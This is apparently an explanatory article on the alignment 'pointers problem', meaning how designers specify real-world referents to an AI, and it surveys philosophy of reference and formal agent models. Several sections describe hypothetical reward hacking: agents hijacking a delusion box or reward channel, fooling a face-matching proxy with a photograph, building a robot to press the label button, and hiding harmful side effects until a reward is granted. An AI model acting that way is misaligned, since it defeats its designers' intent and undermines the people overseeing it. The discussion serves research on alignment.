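# Telling an AI system which people, objects and events in the world it is meant to act on

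## What it means to specify a referent to an algorithm

AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, has a long-standing open problem about reference. People ask for things in the world, such as a cup, a cure or a shutdown, but an algorithm works on numbers, such as sensor readings, stored parameters and training labels, so designers need a way to connect the two. The *referent* of an instruction is the thing in the world it is about. A *pointer* is whatever designers use to pick that thing out for a system, such as a definition, a set of labelled examples, a reward signal or a variable in a model. The problem goes by several names. *Half-baked idea*, a February 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists environmental goals, ontology identification, the pointers problem and eliciting latent knowledge as background to a single difficulty.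 Nobody has yet produced a general method that demonstrably keeps working as a system becomes more capable and its picture of the world changes.

### A cup for Maria

Suppose a family tells its household robot to hand Maria a cup when she wakes. A six-year-old could follow this instruction, which refers to a person, an object and an event. The robot's designers can write code, choose training data and decide which signals come in from the cameras, the microphones and the gripper, but they cannot put Maria, the cup or her waking into the machine.

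The incoming signals are the robot's *observations*, and they contain only a few kinds of measurement: grids of brightness values, air pressure over time, and the force on two rubber fingertips. A capable robot uses them to build a *world model*, an internal representation of its surroundings from which it predicts what its actions will do. For example, the model predicts that the cup will break if the robot lets go of it above a tiled floor. Much of what such a model contains is never sensed directly. The robot's sensors register Maria's eyelids, breathing, movement, posture and perhaps a mumbled reply, and the model infers from these whether she is awake. A quantity that a model infers and never directly observes is a *latent variable*. The observations may not settle its value, since a woman lying still with her eyes shut could be awake or asleep. Similarly, *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth,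 2020) points out that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video feed.

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) explains why a model might contain such a variable by comparing two ways of representing five quantities that tend to move together. A model can store a link between every pair, ten in all, or it can posit one hidden quantity that accounts for all the correlations, with a single link to each of the five. Demski suggests that people favour the hidden quantity when it fits the data at least as well, makes the model shorter to describe, or reduces the computation needed to run it. These reasons of efficiency don't settle whether "awake" is a further fact about Maria or a convenient summary of her eyelids, breathing and so on, and they don't guarantee that a different learner, with different sensors and more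 memory, will posit the same variable.

A model's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and properties it uses to represent the world. The robot's ontology might include graspable solids, heat sources and moving obstacles, but have no category for cups and no way to represent a particular person as the same person after a haircut.

The designers now want to write down the goal. Theoretical work usually does this with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which an idealised agent tries to make as high as possible in expectation. Let U be 1 for every outcome in which Maria wakes and then has a cup in her hand, and 0 for every other outcome. For each available action a, the robot sums P(outcome | a) × U(outcome) over all outcomes, then takes the action with the largest total. To evaluate U, the program needs a test that takes an outcome, in whatever form the robot's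 model represents it, and determines what counts as "Maria", "wakes" and "cup". Arbital's *Goal-concept identification*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, defines a concept as something that sorts states of the world, sharply or fuzzily, into positive and negative instances. For an agent content with any good enough outcome, a goal concept marks out the set of worlds the agent steers towards, and a utility function is the more general version. The definition of U therefore depends on having three concepts in a form that a machine can run, which the designers did not have to begin with.

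In practice, designers use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in that agrees with the intended referent in familiar cases. A face-matching score stands in for Maria, an eyelid detector for waking, and a shape classifier for the cup. These proxies can fail when Maria's twin sister stays the night or somebody leaves a doll's teacup on the counter. Having people label examples does not remove the gap between proxy and referent. Arbital's *AI alignment* describes a user who tries to teach a system the concept "glove" and may end up teaching it "my user's decision to label something a glove", or even "anything that depresses the glove-labeling button". If the designers define success as a high face-matching score, they have given the robot a goal about its own inputs. Getting the cup to Maria herself is an *environmental goal*, a goal about the state of the outside world. The two goals diverge most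 in a system that searches widely over plans, because holding a printed photograph of Maria up to the camera may score as well as finding her, and takes less effort.

### Meaning it, finding it, acting on it

Getting from the family's sentence to a cup in Maria's hand takes three pieces of work, which discussions of the subject often run together.

Someone has to decide what the family means, including whether a travel mug counts as a cup, and whether Maria has woken if she stirs at three in the morning, turns her pillow over and goes back to sleep. People can answer such questions, even if a few of the answers are arbitrary. However much machine learning improves, a system will still need some evidence of what the family wants in order to answer them.

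Even after people settle what a word means, that meaning is still in their heads, and someone has to find what it corresponds to in the robot's world model. *The Pointers Problem*, a short Alignment Forum wiki entry, illustrates the relation between model and world with a chair. If an agent's model contains a chair, the model is useful only if some function f maps that chair to the chair in the room, and the problem is to figure out f. This picture is helpful but slightly too simple, because it assumes that every item in the model has a counterpart in the room. Wentworth asks instead "what functions of what variables (if any)" in the environment, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in someone's world model. The words "if any" allow for concepts with no counterpart, such as ghosts, while "functions of" covers a likelier problem in a kitchen, where the family's word "cup"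 corresponds to a complicated combination of a thousand numbers in the robot's model rather than to any single number.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, studies a small version of this problem in *Finding gliders in the game of life*. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and a glider is a small pattern of live cells that travels diagonally across it. A program can predict every cell perfectly without having a variable for gliders. Gliders still appear in the grid, but anyone who wants to give a system a goal about them has to locate them in a model that has no variable for them. To do this, ARC searches for the reason behind particular correlations in a model's output. ARC chose the Game of Life because it is much simpler than real physics, and holds that the same method would apply to locating a strawberry in a model built from quantum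 field theory.

Good prediction of human speech is weaker evidence than it seems that an AI system shares the speakers' referents. A commenter on Wentworth's post distinguished two things people may mean when they expect an advanced AI to "know what I mean". The AI might translate a person's concepts into its own so that both pick out the same things in the world, or it might just be very good at predicting what the person will do, given the words the person uses. A robot with only the second ability could predict every remark the family will ever make about cups, but its designers would still not know which part of its model, if any, covers the same objects as the family's word "cup". They need to know that, or have some other way to pick out those objects, before they can build a goal around them.

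Finally, the robot's behaviour has to depend on the thing found. Another commenter under the post illustrated this with a thought experiment. Someone talks with an alien about human happiness until both agree on what the term refers to, but the alien turns out not to care about human happiness at all. The commenter argued that if a pointers problem remains, it is very different from the one posed by a child who believes in ghosts, where nothing in the world corresponds to the concept. He had earlier proposed the name "motivation problem" for getting an agent to care about something its model already represents, and had described alignment as the pointers problem plus the motivation problem.

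Wentworth did not accept this division. He had already described an AI trained to maximise how often a person pushes a button. The person promises to push it in exchange for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still hand over a design with side effects that nobody is likely to notice until after the button is pushed. The commenter agreed with the example but counted the choice of a training signal as part of the motivation problem. Wentworth held that the training signal has to be aimed at what the person means, and that aiming it is part of the pointers problem. The commenter objected that what counts as a "pointer" then depends on the system. An alien that already obeys would need only an English phrase, one that learns by reward would need a few labelled examples, and one that responds only to neurosurgery would need a map of its neurons.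 In that last case, the word covers something close to a whole alignment scheme. Wentworth answered that the task is the same in each case, which is to make sure that the phrase, the examples or the map picks out the intended thing and nothing else. He counted getting the system to follow the specification, once it exists, as a separate problem.

Both have a point, as the robot shows. Its designers might discover precisely which numbers in its model track whether Maria is awake, while its training has left it delivering the cup whenever the alarm clock stops. They have then found the right concept, but the robot's behaviour depends on something else, so the commenter is right that success at one is no evidence of success at the other. But if the designers try to repair this by rewarding the robot for deliveries to a woken Maria, they need a signal that comes on when Maria is awake and at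 no other time, so they have to choose a pointer again. *The technical alignment problem*, part ten of a series on brain-like AI, makes a related distinction between the concepts in a system's world model and the value the system attaches to plans built out of them. In that series, "outer alignment" means that the built-in reward reflects how well the system is following the designer's intention, and "inner alignment" means that the appeal of an imagined plan accurately reflects the reward the plan would bring. Wentworth, in the same exchange of comments, described outer alignment as mostly the pointers problem.

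All of this assumes that a machine's world model is separate from its goal. A commenter on Arbital doubted that anyone could tell the subproblems apart, or say which were real, without at least a rough account of the whole system. The reply conceded part of this, saying that the problem has a clear formulation for idealised agents with unlimited computing power, but that a separable goal is harder to identify in a neural network trained by reinforcement. A robot that maps camera frames straight to motor commands may have no component identifiable as its goal, and then finding the cup in its model and making its behaviour depend on the cup are hard to separate even in principle. This limits the scheme, but the scheme still helps with diagnosis. A robot can make a wrong delivery because the family never decided whether travel mugs count as cups, because its model lumps cups with bowls, or because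 its policy doesn't use an accurate representation of cups.

### Simple goals and complex values

This problem is different from the complexity of human values, a better-known problem with which it is easily confused. The better-known problem concerns the content of those values. People care about a great many things, and a designer who leaves one out may get an outcome that is excellent on the listed items and terrible on the missing one. A robot that knocks over Maria's grandmother on the way to the bedroom is an example of this.

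The Arbital entry considers the goal "just give Sally a strawberry" and sets aside side effects, the choice of safe plans (ones that don't involve mugging people for strawberries, for example), the full list of human values, and any philosophical doubt about what "strawberry" ought to mean. It assumes that people have a good enough idea of what they intend, at least when nobody is deliberately trying to fool them. The remaining problem, still unsolved, is how to convey a concept that separates edible strawberries from plastic ones and safe ones from poisonous ones. Maria's cup is a similar case. Nobody needs a theory of the good life to want a cup, but the designers still don't know how to write "cup" so that it refers to cups.

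The problem would also remain if moral philosophers produced a complete and correct list of human values in English. The list would use words like "person", "pain" and "promise", and we would still have to specify to an algorithm what each one refers to, as we do with "cup". This is why Wentworth hopes readers will conclude that the conceptual difficulty lies in the "pointers" part and not in the "values" part.

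The cup example leaves out some of what makes the larger case hard. Demski lists five problems that people conflate under the heading of pointers, with Goodhart's law in the background (his gloss is that an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimise). The mismatch between human and machine ontologies applies directly to the robot, and so does identifiability, the problem that many different goals fit the same evidence however much of it there is. Other problems hardly arise. Demski's "amplified values" problem is that humans cannot evaluate whole worlds well enough for anyone to want their raw verdicts optimised. A family can see whether there is a cup in Maria's hand, though nobody can check the happiness of strangers that way. Success on cups would therefore leave much of the larger problem unsolved, although a method that failed on them would have little chance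 with happiness.

### The claim that this is the main barrier

In 2020, Wentworth called this problem "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now". He applied this claim to both "principled" AI, which rests on a theory of how the system works, and "prosaic" AI, which comes from scaling up existing machine learning. He argued from a formal model of a human as an agent whose utility depends on latent variables. He made one major exception for AI that purely mimics humans, which he thought has mostly unrelated problems that stem from the shortcomings of humans, especially in groups.

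The cup example shows why imitation is an exception. When a robot reproduces a human carer's recorded movements, the recordings give its designers the target. Nobody has to define "cup" for the robot because the carer already identified the cup. It is less clear how far the exception applies to language models. Developers first train them to imitate human text, then train them further on ratings and rewards. This further training moves them away from pure imitation, though perhaps not completely.

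Readers have disputed the claim on other grounds. A later reviewer, commenting under the post, called the question important "but not that novel" and noted its closeness to earlier work on agents whose ontology changes. This objection is more about credit than about whether the claim is true, and posts from as late as August 2026 still link to Wentworth's. A more damaging objection came from a commenter writing after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. The commenter observed that such a model, when put in control of a robot and asked for the butter, passes the butter and does not suppose that the speaker wants some other butter further away. On this view, a machine can learn what we mean from a large amount of text, without any theory. This is fair evidence that understanding everyday requests is no longer much of an obstacle. It is weaker evidence about reference under pressure,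 because any decent proxy for butter will pick out the butter at an ordinary breakfast table.

Different words in Wentworth's sentence need different evidence. Whether the barrier is "conceptual" depends partly on philosophical theories of reference and analyses of idealised agents, which can show whether the question has a definite answer, and partly on theorems about when two models must share a concept. Whether it is "primary" depends on how many safety proposals need a referent that they do not supply. For example, a proposal to make an AI accept shutdown avoids human values, but its designers must still identify a shutdown. Whether it is a "barrier" in practice depends on how much error in a specification a system can tolerate before it does harm. Other evidence on this point comes from experiments that check whether trained networks learn the intended concept and act on it, and from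 systems in use, where people can compare what they asked for with what they got.

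## Philosophical arguments about how symbols get their referents

Philosophers of language have argued for decades over what makes the word "cup" refer to cups rather than to handles or the sight of a cup. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that nothing does, so no word has a single determinate referent. He and most of those who answered him were writing about human speakers, but their arguments also apply to other symbols, including those in a robot's world model.

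### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's thought experiment about a translator among speakers of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "gavagai", and the translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". Once she has worked out the words for yes and no, she can test the guess by pointing at other animals and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker assents when she points at a rabbit of another colour and dissents when she points at an owl. Quine thought she could have no better evidence than this, because he held that words have no meaning beyond what people's observable behaviour reveals.

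A second translator might guess "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of one, such as an ear. Every yes or no that supports the first guess therefore supports the second equally well.

To find out whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", a translator could point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes rules out "rabbit part" only if the native expression translated as "is the same as" does mean that. It might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then a yes fits both translations. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this test. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard thought it would always fail, because a strange enough translation can fit the results of any further test.

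Quine concluded that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to, not that the translator needs more evidence. He believed that the physical facts fix all the facts there are, and the relevant ones here, the speaker's dispositions to say yes and no, leave the referent open. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence leaves every theory open, including theories about trees, and that nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation is worse off, because rival translations remain even after we have settled on a complete theory of nature. He still accepted translation as a practical matter. The translator writes "rabbit" because she treats the speaker as seeing the world much as she does.

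Quine's problem arises for designers even if they don't accept his conclusion. A person who labels pictures for a machine is supplying assents and dissents, and the machine may learn any concept that fits them. Rabbit parts are present exactly when rabbits are, so the same labels fit both concepts. But a robot told to fetch ten gavagai needs ten rabbits if the word means "rabbit" and only one if it means "rabbit part". Quine could reinterpret "ten" as well, but the robot would still bring back either one rabbit or ten.

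### Shuffling the referents

The possible referents of "gavagai" are all found in the same place. A second argument allows referents much further from the intended one. It uses a proxy function, Quine's term for a rule that swaps each object for another. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls this Quine's favourite argument for the inscrutability of reference.

An imaginary world contains three objects, a cup, a spoon and a clock, and only the cup is ceramic. Its language has a name for each object and one predicate, "is ceramic". A new interpretation of the language shifts every name along by one object and shifts the predicate in the same way.

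| Expression | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Cup" | the cup | the spoon |
| "Spoon" | the spoon | the clock |
| "Clock" | the clock | the cup |
| "is ceramic" applies to | the cup | the spoon |
| "Cup is ceramic" | true | true |
| "Spoon is ceramic" | false | false |
| "Clock is ceramic" | false | false |

On the shifted reading, "Cup is ceramic" is true because "Cup" now names the spoon and "is ceramic" now applies only to the spoon. Sentences built from these three with "and", "or" and "not" also keep their truth values, as does "something is ceramic", since the predicate still applies to one object. In general, if π is the shuffle, an object a belongs to a set F exactly when π(a) belongs to the shuffled set π(F), so no sentence changes its truth value, even though every name has changed its referent. Three objects allow 3! = 6 such readings, counting the ordinary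 one, and ten objects allow 3,628,800. Even if every sentence stored in a robot's memory is true, that alone does not connect its word "Cup" to the cup.

Hilary Putnam extended this reasoning to science as a whole. His argument uses "model" in the logician's sense, meaning a choice of objects and referents on which all of a theory's sentences come out true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* sets it out roughly as follows:

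1. Take an ideal theory T, one that passes every observational and theoretical test we can conceive of. Assume that T is consistent, that we can write it in first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), and that the world is infinite, as T says it is.
2. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind has a model.
3. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, it also has a model of the same size as the world, although the objects in that model might all be numbers.
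4. Pair each of those objects with one object in the world, and let the words of T refer accordingly. T is now true of the world.

Anyone who thinks that T could still be false has to explain why these referents are not the intended ones, even though they pass every test. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) thought the argument hardly needed the famous theorems. Its working premise is that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, unless the theory is inconsistent or the world has too few things in it. According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam did not believe that reference is so indeterminate. He meant the absurd result to discredit metaphysical realism, which holds that even an ideal theory might be false.

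### Causes and natural kinds

Putnam had earlier helped develop the best-known answer, that causes connect words to things. In *Meaning and reference*, Putnam (1973) argued that no notion of meaning can satisfy two assumptions of the traditional theory at once: that knowing a meaning is just being in a certain psychological state, and that meaning determines what a term applies to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, retell his example of Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the stuff in its rivers is a compound called XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water", but the word refers to H₂O here and XYZ there. The referents differ because a different substance figures in the word's history on each planet.

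Saul Kripke described the history that connects a word to its referent as an initial naming followed by a chain of speakers, each of whom picks up the word from others. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts about what some words refer to. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech, because their word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

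A causal account of reference offers a reply to the shuffle, since cups, not spoons, cause people to say "cup". Putnam answered that such an account is "just more theory", meaning more sentences whose words, including "causes", we can reinterpret like the rest. Lewis thought this confused two requirements, because a causal constraint requires a reading of our words to fit the actual causal connections, not to make our sentences about causation true.

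If a sensor ties "is ceramic" to the cup in the three-object world, only two of the six readings remain, the ordinary one and one that swaps the spoon and the clock. Tying "Spoon" to the spoon as well leaves only the ordinary reading. Lewis conceded that a sceptic can keep asking what the words we use to describe the constraint refer to, and that the rules of debate favour the sceptic. Designers are in a better position than the debater because they can install the connection, which has its effect whether or not anyone has described it in words.

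Lewis's own solution relied on the referents and not on their causes. Most collections of things are arbitrary, and he proposed that a few are far more *eligible* to be meant because they follow real similarities in nature. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives the example of being negatively charged, which on Lewis's view is much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge are the most eligible, and other properties are less eligible the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to physics. Cats and pencils need long chains, and arbitrary collections need far longer ones. The correct interpretation of a language best balances choosing eligible referents with making what its speakers say true.

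Lewis's appeal to nature's divisions would rule out most shuffled readings, but it does little to settle whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. In a footnote, Lewis admits that undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible as referents than rabbits, if at all. *Access to reference magnets bitter pill* (2017) discusses another objection, from Tim Button and Jared Warren, who ask how people could have come to recognise nature's divisions. Designers face a practical version of this question, because eligibility helps only if the machine's learning process favours the same categories as people do. Natural latents, a mathematical relative of Lewis's idea, replace his appeal to nature with conditions on a probability distribution.

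### Harnad's grounding problem

In his 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a machine's symbols get their referents. He compared a program that defines its symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, gives the similar example of a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a script nobody can read. A short text in both Linear A and English would make the whole encyclopaedia readable, but only because the reader already connects English words to things in the world.

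Harnad proposed building symbols from the senses. A system first forms internal copies of its sensory input, which let it tell one input from another. With feedback on how it sorts things, it then learns to detect the features that reliably separate members of a category from everything else. He thought neural networks were well suited to this learning. The names of these categories are the system's basic symbols, and it can define others by combining them. A system that has grounded "horse" and "stripes" this way can learn "zebra" from a description, without having seen one.

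A detector trained on sorted examples supplies the connection to the world that the dictionary lacks, but it can still learn to detect the wrong thing, as in Arbital's glove example.

### Armstrong's test

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wanted to make grounding measurable. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, he proposed that a variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable x in the world, across a set of environments E, if and only if knowing X lets one predict x well within E. One measure of how well X predicts x is mutual information, I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x | X), where H(x) is the uncertainty about x and H(x | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known.

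Armstrong gives the example of a network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs. If half the pictures show each, a perfect classifier's output carries one bit of information about species and one bit about colour, the most that a yes-or-no question allows. He says that asking which of the two the output stands for has no real meaning in that environment. If the pictures also include white cats and black dogs in the same numbers, an output that follows colour still carries one bit about colour but none about species.

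A thermostat shows why the range of environments matters. In a laboratory, the signal inside it tracks the temperature of the room almost perfectly. If someone leaves its thermometer in the sun or connects a different wire, the signal still tracks the current in the wire but no longer tracks the room's temperature. Armstrong concludes that "measuring current" is the better description of what the device does. A person who wants the right temperature can move the thermometer into the shade, and can resist a clumsy attempt at deception, though perhaps not a very intelligent one. Armstrong therefore asks what a symbol is grounded as, and in which contexts, rather than whether it is grounded. On this approach, "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are equivalent as long as no situation distinguishes them.

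The test assumes that someone has already chosen X and x, and Armstrong later explained why this is a problem. Suppose a guard watches a greenhouse for intruders. The guard's belief that someone is inside correlates with intruders, but it correlates even better with an artificial variable that also counts convincing mannequins and leaves out intruders disguised as tables. We could even define a variable by listing every state of a nearby waterfall that happens to occur while the guard holds the belief. Armstrong proposes penalising complicated definitions, an approach similar to Lewis's chains of definability.

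A similar difficulty arises inside the agent. A superintelligence with access to everything the guard sees and hears could compute a better estimate than the guard's own, but the guard's thinking might not involve that estimate at all. Armstrong concluded that the method is suitable for checking variables chosen on other grounds, but fails if we search for the pair that correlates best. This seriously limits the method, because an automated search for a "cup" variable would be a search of that kind.

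### Whether language models' words refer

In 2020 Armstrong thought the symbols of the GPT models were almost certainly ungrounded, and expected this to limit the models to roughly human ability. Mandelkern and Linzen treat reference as entirely separate from ability. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved the theorem. Luke can refer to Peano even if he knows nothing of him beyond one mistaken sentence he read. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this is because Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

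A language model trained on the same sentence also receives words with that history. In their view, the common objection that a model has access only to the form of words therefore fails, because Luke's information about Peano is no better. The remaining question is whether the model belongs to the speech community, which they don't claim to have settled. Membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They also describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber, learns language through a screen, and seems able to refer to things outside. The case shows that contact with the referent is unnecessary, but Izzy is human, and most readers will grant him the intentions that are in dispute for a model.

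Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply that the argument applies only to names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". It is unclear what object the history of "democracy" could lead back to, or where "here" is when a language model produces the word. They also think a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled English would obviously have no philosophical significance, however fluent it became. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree, because those trails have no history of use, so the example is compatible with both views.

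Their deeper disagreement is about what refers at all. Baggio and Murphy argue that people refer by means of words, using intentions and mental structures that language models lack. They still want readers to be able to call a model's statements true or false, so they suggest that its text can be *about* electrons even though the model cannot refer to them.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five positions in this debate and defends a sixth, that both internal world models and external histories ground reference. He suggests that names depend more naturally on histories, and colours on world models. His main evidence is that researchers can extract bilingual dictionaries by matching the geometry of word representations in two languages, without any example translations. He argues that this would be impossible if models learned only how words relate to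 one another within a language. The matching works because the distances between words stay fixed, whereas the predicate in the shuffle does not. But the matching connects one representation to another, and Søgaard calls the result "weak" referential semantics, reserving "strong" for reference to the world itself.

He also rejects the view that models gain reference only through human feedback. If such training left a model unchanged, the trained and untrained models would be identical, yet only the trained model's words would refer. Externalists may accept this result, since in the Twin Earth thought experiment speakers with the same beliefs use words that refer to different things.

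### What carries over to engineering

Suppose a robot's only belief about Peano is that he proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel actually did, and we ask it to hand Peano a cup. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, the robot's word "Peano" refers to Peano if the robot belongs to the speech community. But the robot takes the cup to Gödel, because he is the man who fits its belief. The history that fixes the referent lies outside the robot and has no effect on its choice of action. With a correct theory of reference, we could therefore recognize that the robot had gone to the wrong man and still not know how to build one that goes to the right man.

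Deference comes closest to a usable procedure, because a robot that is unsure about beeches can ask a botanist. Its designers then have to specify who counts as a botanist and make the robot's choice of tree depend on the botanist's answer. Adding Kripke's books to its training data would not create that dependence because, as Lewis argued against Putnam, describing a constraint does not impose it.

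Labels alone will not distinguish between possible referents that always occur together, so designers need some physical connection to the intended referent, a learner that favours the categories people use, or preferably both. They do not have to choose between two referents if nothing the system does could ever separate them. But a more capable system can create more situations, including ones in which Maria and a photograph of her are in different rooms. Armstrong's test therefore has to include environments the system could create, not only the household as it is today.

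## Goals defined by sensor readings, rewards or labelled examples

A machine's inputs already connect it physically to the things its designers mean, so they can define its goal in terms of those inputs. They can tell the household robot to maximise a face-matching score, a reward that somebody sends from a keypad, or its agreement with a set of labels. In each case, the robot's utility is some function U(o₁, …, oₙ) of the inputs o₁, …, oₙ it receives, and the state of the bedroom doesn't appear in that function.

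Two worlds that produce the same inputs therefore have the same utility. Suppose Maria is holding a cup in one world, and in the other a small screen over the camera plays a film of her holding a cup. If the frames match, U gives both worlds the same number. Choosing a different U won't help, because any function gives the same output for identical inputs. The robot still has a reason to act on the bedroom, since it normally causes the frames. But the robot has no reason to prefer that cause to any other cause of the same frames, so it will use whichever is easier to produce or more reliable.

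### AIXI and the delusion box

It would be convenient if enough intelligence cured this. To see whether it would, theorists study AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the setting as a repeated exchange, in which the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and chooses each action as follows:

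1. Discard every program that conflicts with the history of actions and observations so far.
2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much.
3. For each available action, add up the future reward that the weighted programs predict, assuming the best choices afterwards.
4. Take the action with the highest total.

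No real computer could run AIXI. Heinisch notes in *Universal agents and utility functions* that it needs infinite computing power and a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will ever finish. AIXI is still useful to study because its designers can't blame a lack of intelligence when it does something they would hate. According to *Delusion Box*, a short wiki entry, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

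In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau placed a "delusion box" between the environment and an AIXI-like agent's senses. At every step, the agent acts on the environment and also chooses a program for the box, which can turn incoming observations into any others. At first, the box leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents, differing mainly in their utility functions, would come to use the box.

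A *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises reward, which arrives as part of its observations, so it would set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability that the box exists and r the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 67% for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, and 91% for one that expects 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration will make the agent sure enough that the box exists.

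A *goal-seeking agent* gets utility once, when its observations pass a test, and the utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose the agent could pass the test in ten steps by doing the task, or in three by using a box that fakes its observations. Using the box then has higher expected utility if the probability that it works exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. A *prediction-seeking agent* gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it would use the box to produce predictable observations.

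Only the *knowledge-seeking agent*, which gets utility for ruling out possible environments, would avoid constant use of the box, because it learns very little from a stream that it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau offer arguments rather than full proofs, and their argument here strictly covers a version of the agent that already knows its environment. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, this agent has no goal about cups either, and it might drop one on Maria because it could learn a good deal from doing so.

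### Goals about the agent's own model

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, started from the fact that people don't usually behave like the first three agents. He was confident that his dogs were resting in the kitchen, although he could neither see nor hear them, and he cared about their happiness as his mental model represented it. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed building agents that do the same. The agent first infers the most probable model q from its history h of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the hidden states z of that model:

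u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here u_q scores a history together with one possible sequence of hidden states. The sum runs over all such sequences, with each score weighted by the probability of its sequence.

In one of his examples, a switch in the environment keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch, and it can overwrite its own sensor with any reading. If it watches the switch, it predicts three steps in four correctly and guesses the other, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the sensor overwritten, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent therefore leaves its sensor alone, since changing the reading doesn't move the switch.

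This solves the delusion box problem, at least in Hibbard's two examples, though he offers no general proof. He also points out that an agent in a perfectly predictable environment no longer needs to observe it once its model is accurate. The larger difficulty is that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard has them write a *specification*, made of text, images, recordings or almost anything else, which a program later matches to some structure in the model. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. He acknowledges that a specification may match nothing, but he thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write good ones, and he assumes that matching algorithms will be available.

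That assumption leaves unsolved most of the problem this approach was meant to address. Given photographs of Maria, a matching program might select the model's variable for Maria or its variable for things that look like Maria. The model can also be wrong. Hibbard's later note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he concedes that errors in the model become errors in the utility function, and that even a good model only approximates what the designers intended. The match can also change as the agent keeps learning, which is the difficulty behind the diamond maximiser, an imagined agent whose only goal is to make diamond.

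In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, included "generalizable environmental goals" in its research agenda for advanced machine learning. Hibbard's proposal defines such a goal using variables in the AI's learned model of its environment, but leaves open how to select the right variable. The obvious way in machine learning is to use labelled examples.

### The strawberry on the pedestal

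Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* works through a case in which designers ask an AI to put a strawberry on the pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, a person called User1 puts various objects on the pedestal. A second person, User2, watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each positive label comes at the end of a causal chain:

1. A farm grows a strawberry.
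2. User1 carries it to the pedestal.
3. The strawberry sits on the pedestal.
4. User2 sees it.
5. User2 judges that it is a strawberry.
6. User2 presses the button.

The designers mean the third link, but the AI receives the sixth. Concepts about other links also fit the training data well. An AI that learned "comes from a strawberry farm" might reject a good strawberry grown in a laboratory. One that learned "makes User2 think it's a strawberry" could make a realistic plastic one. One that learned "gets the button pressed" could build a robot to press the button.

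Concepts about later links in the causal chain, such as the button, can fit the labels better than the intended concept does. Strawberries affect the label only through User2 and the button, so a concept about the button covers those effects. It also covers causes that have nothing to do with strawberries. In one of Arbital's examples, User2 slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. A banana peel on the control room floor predicts that label, while no fact about strawberries does.

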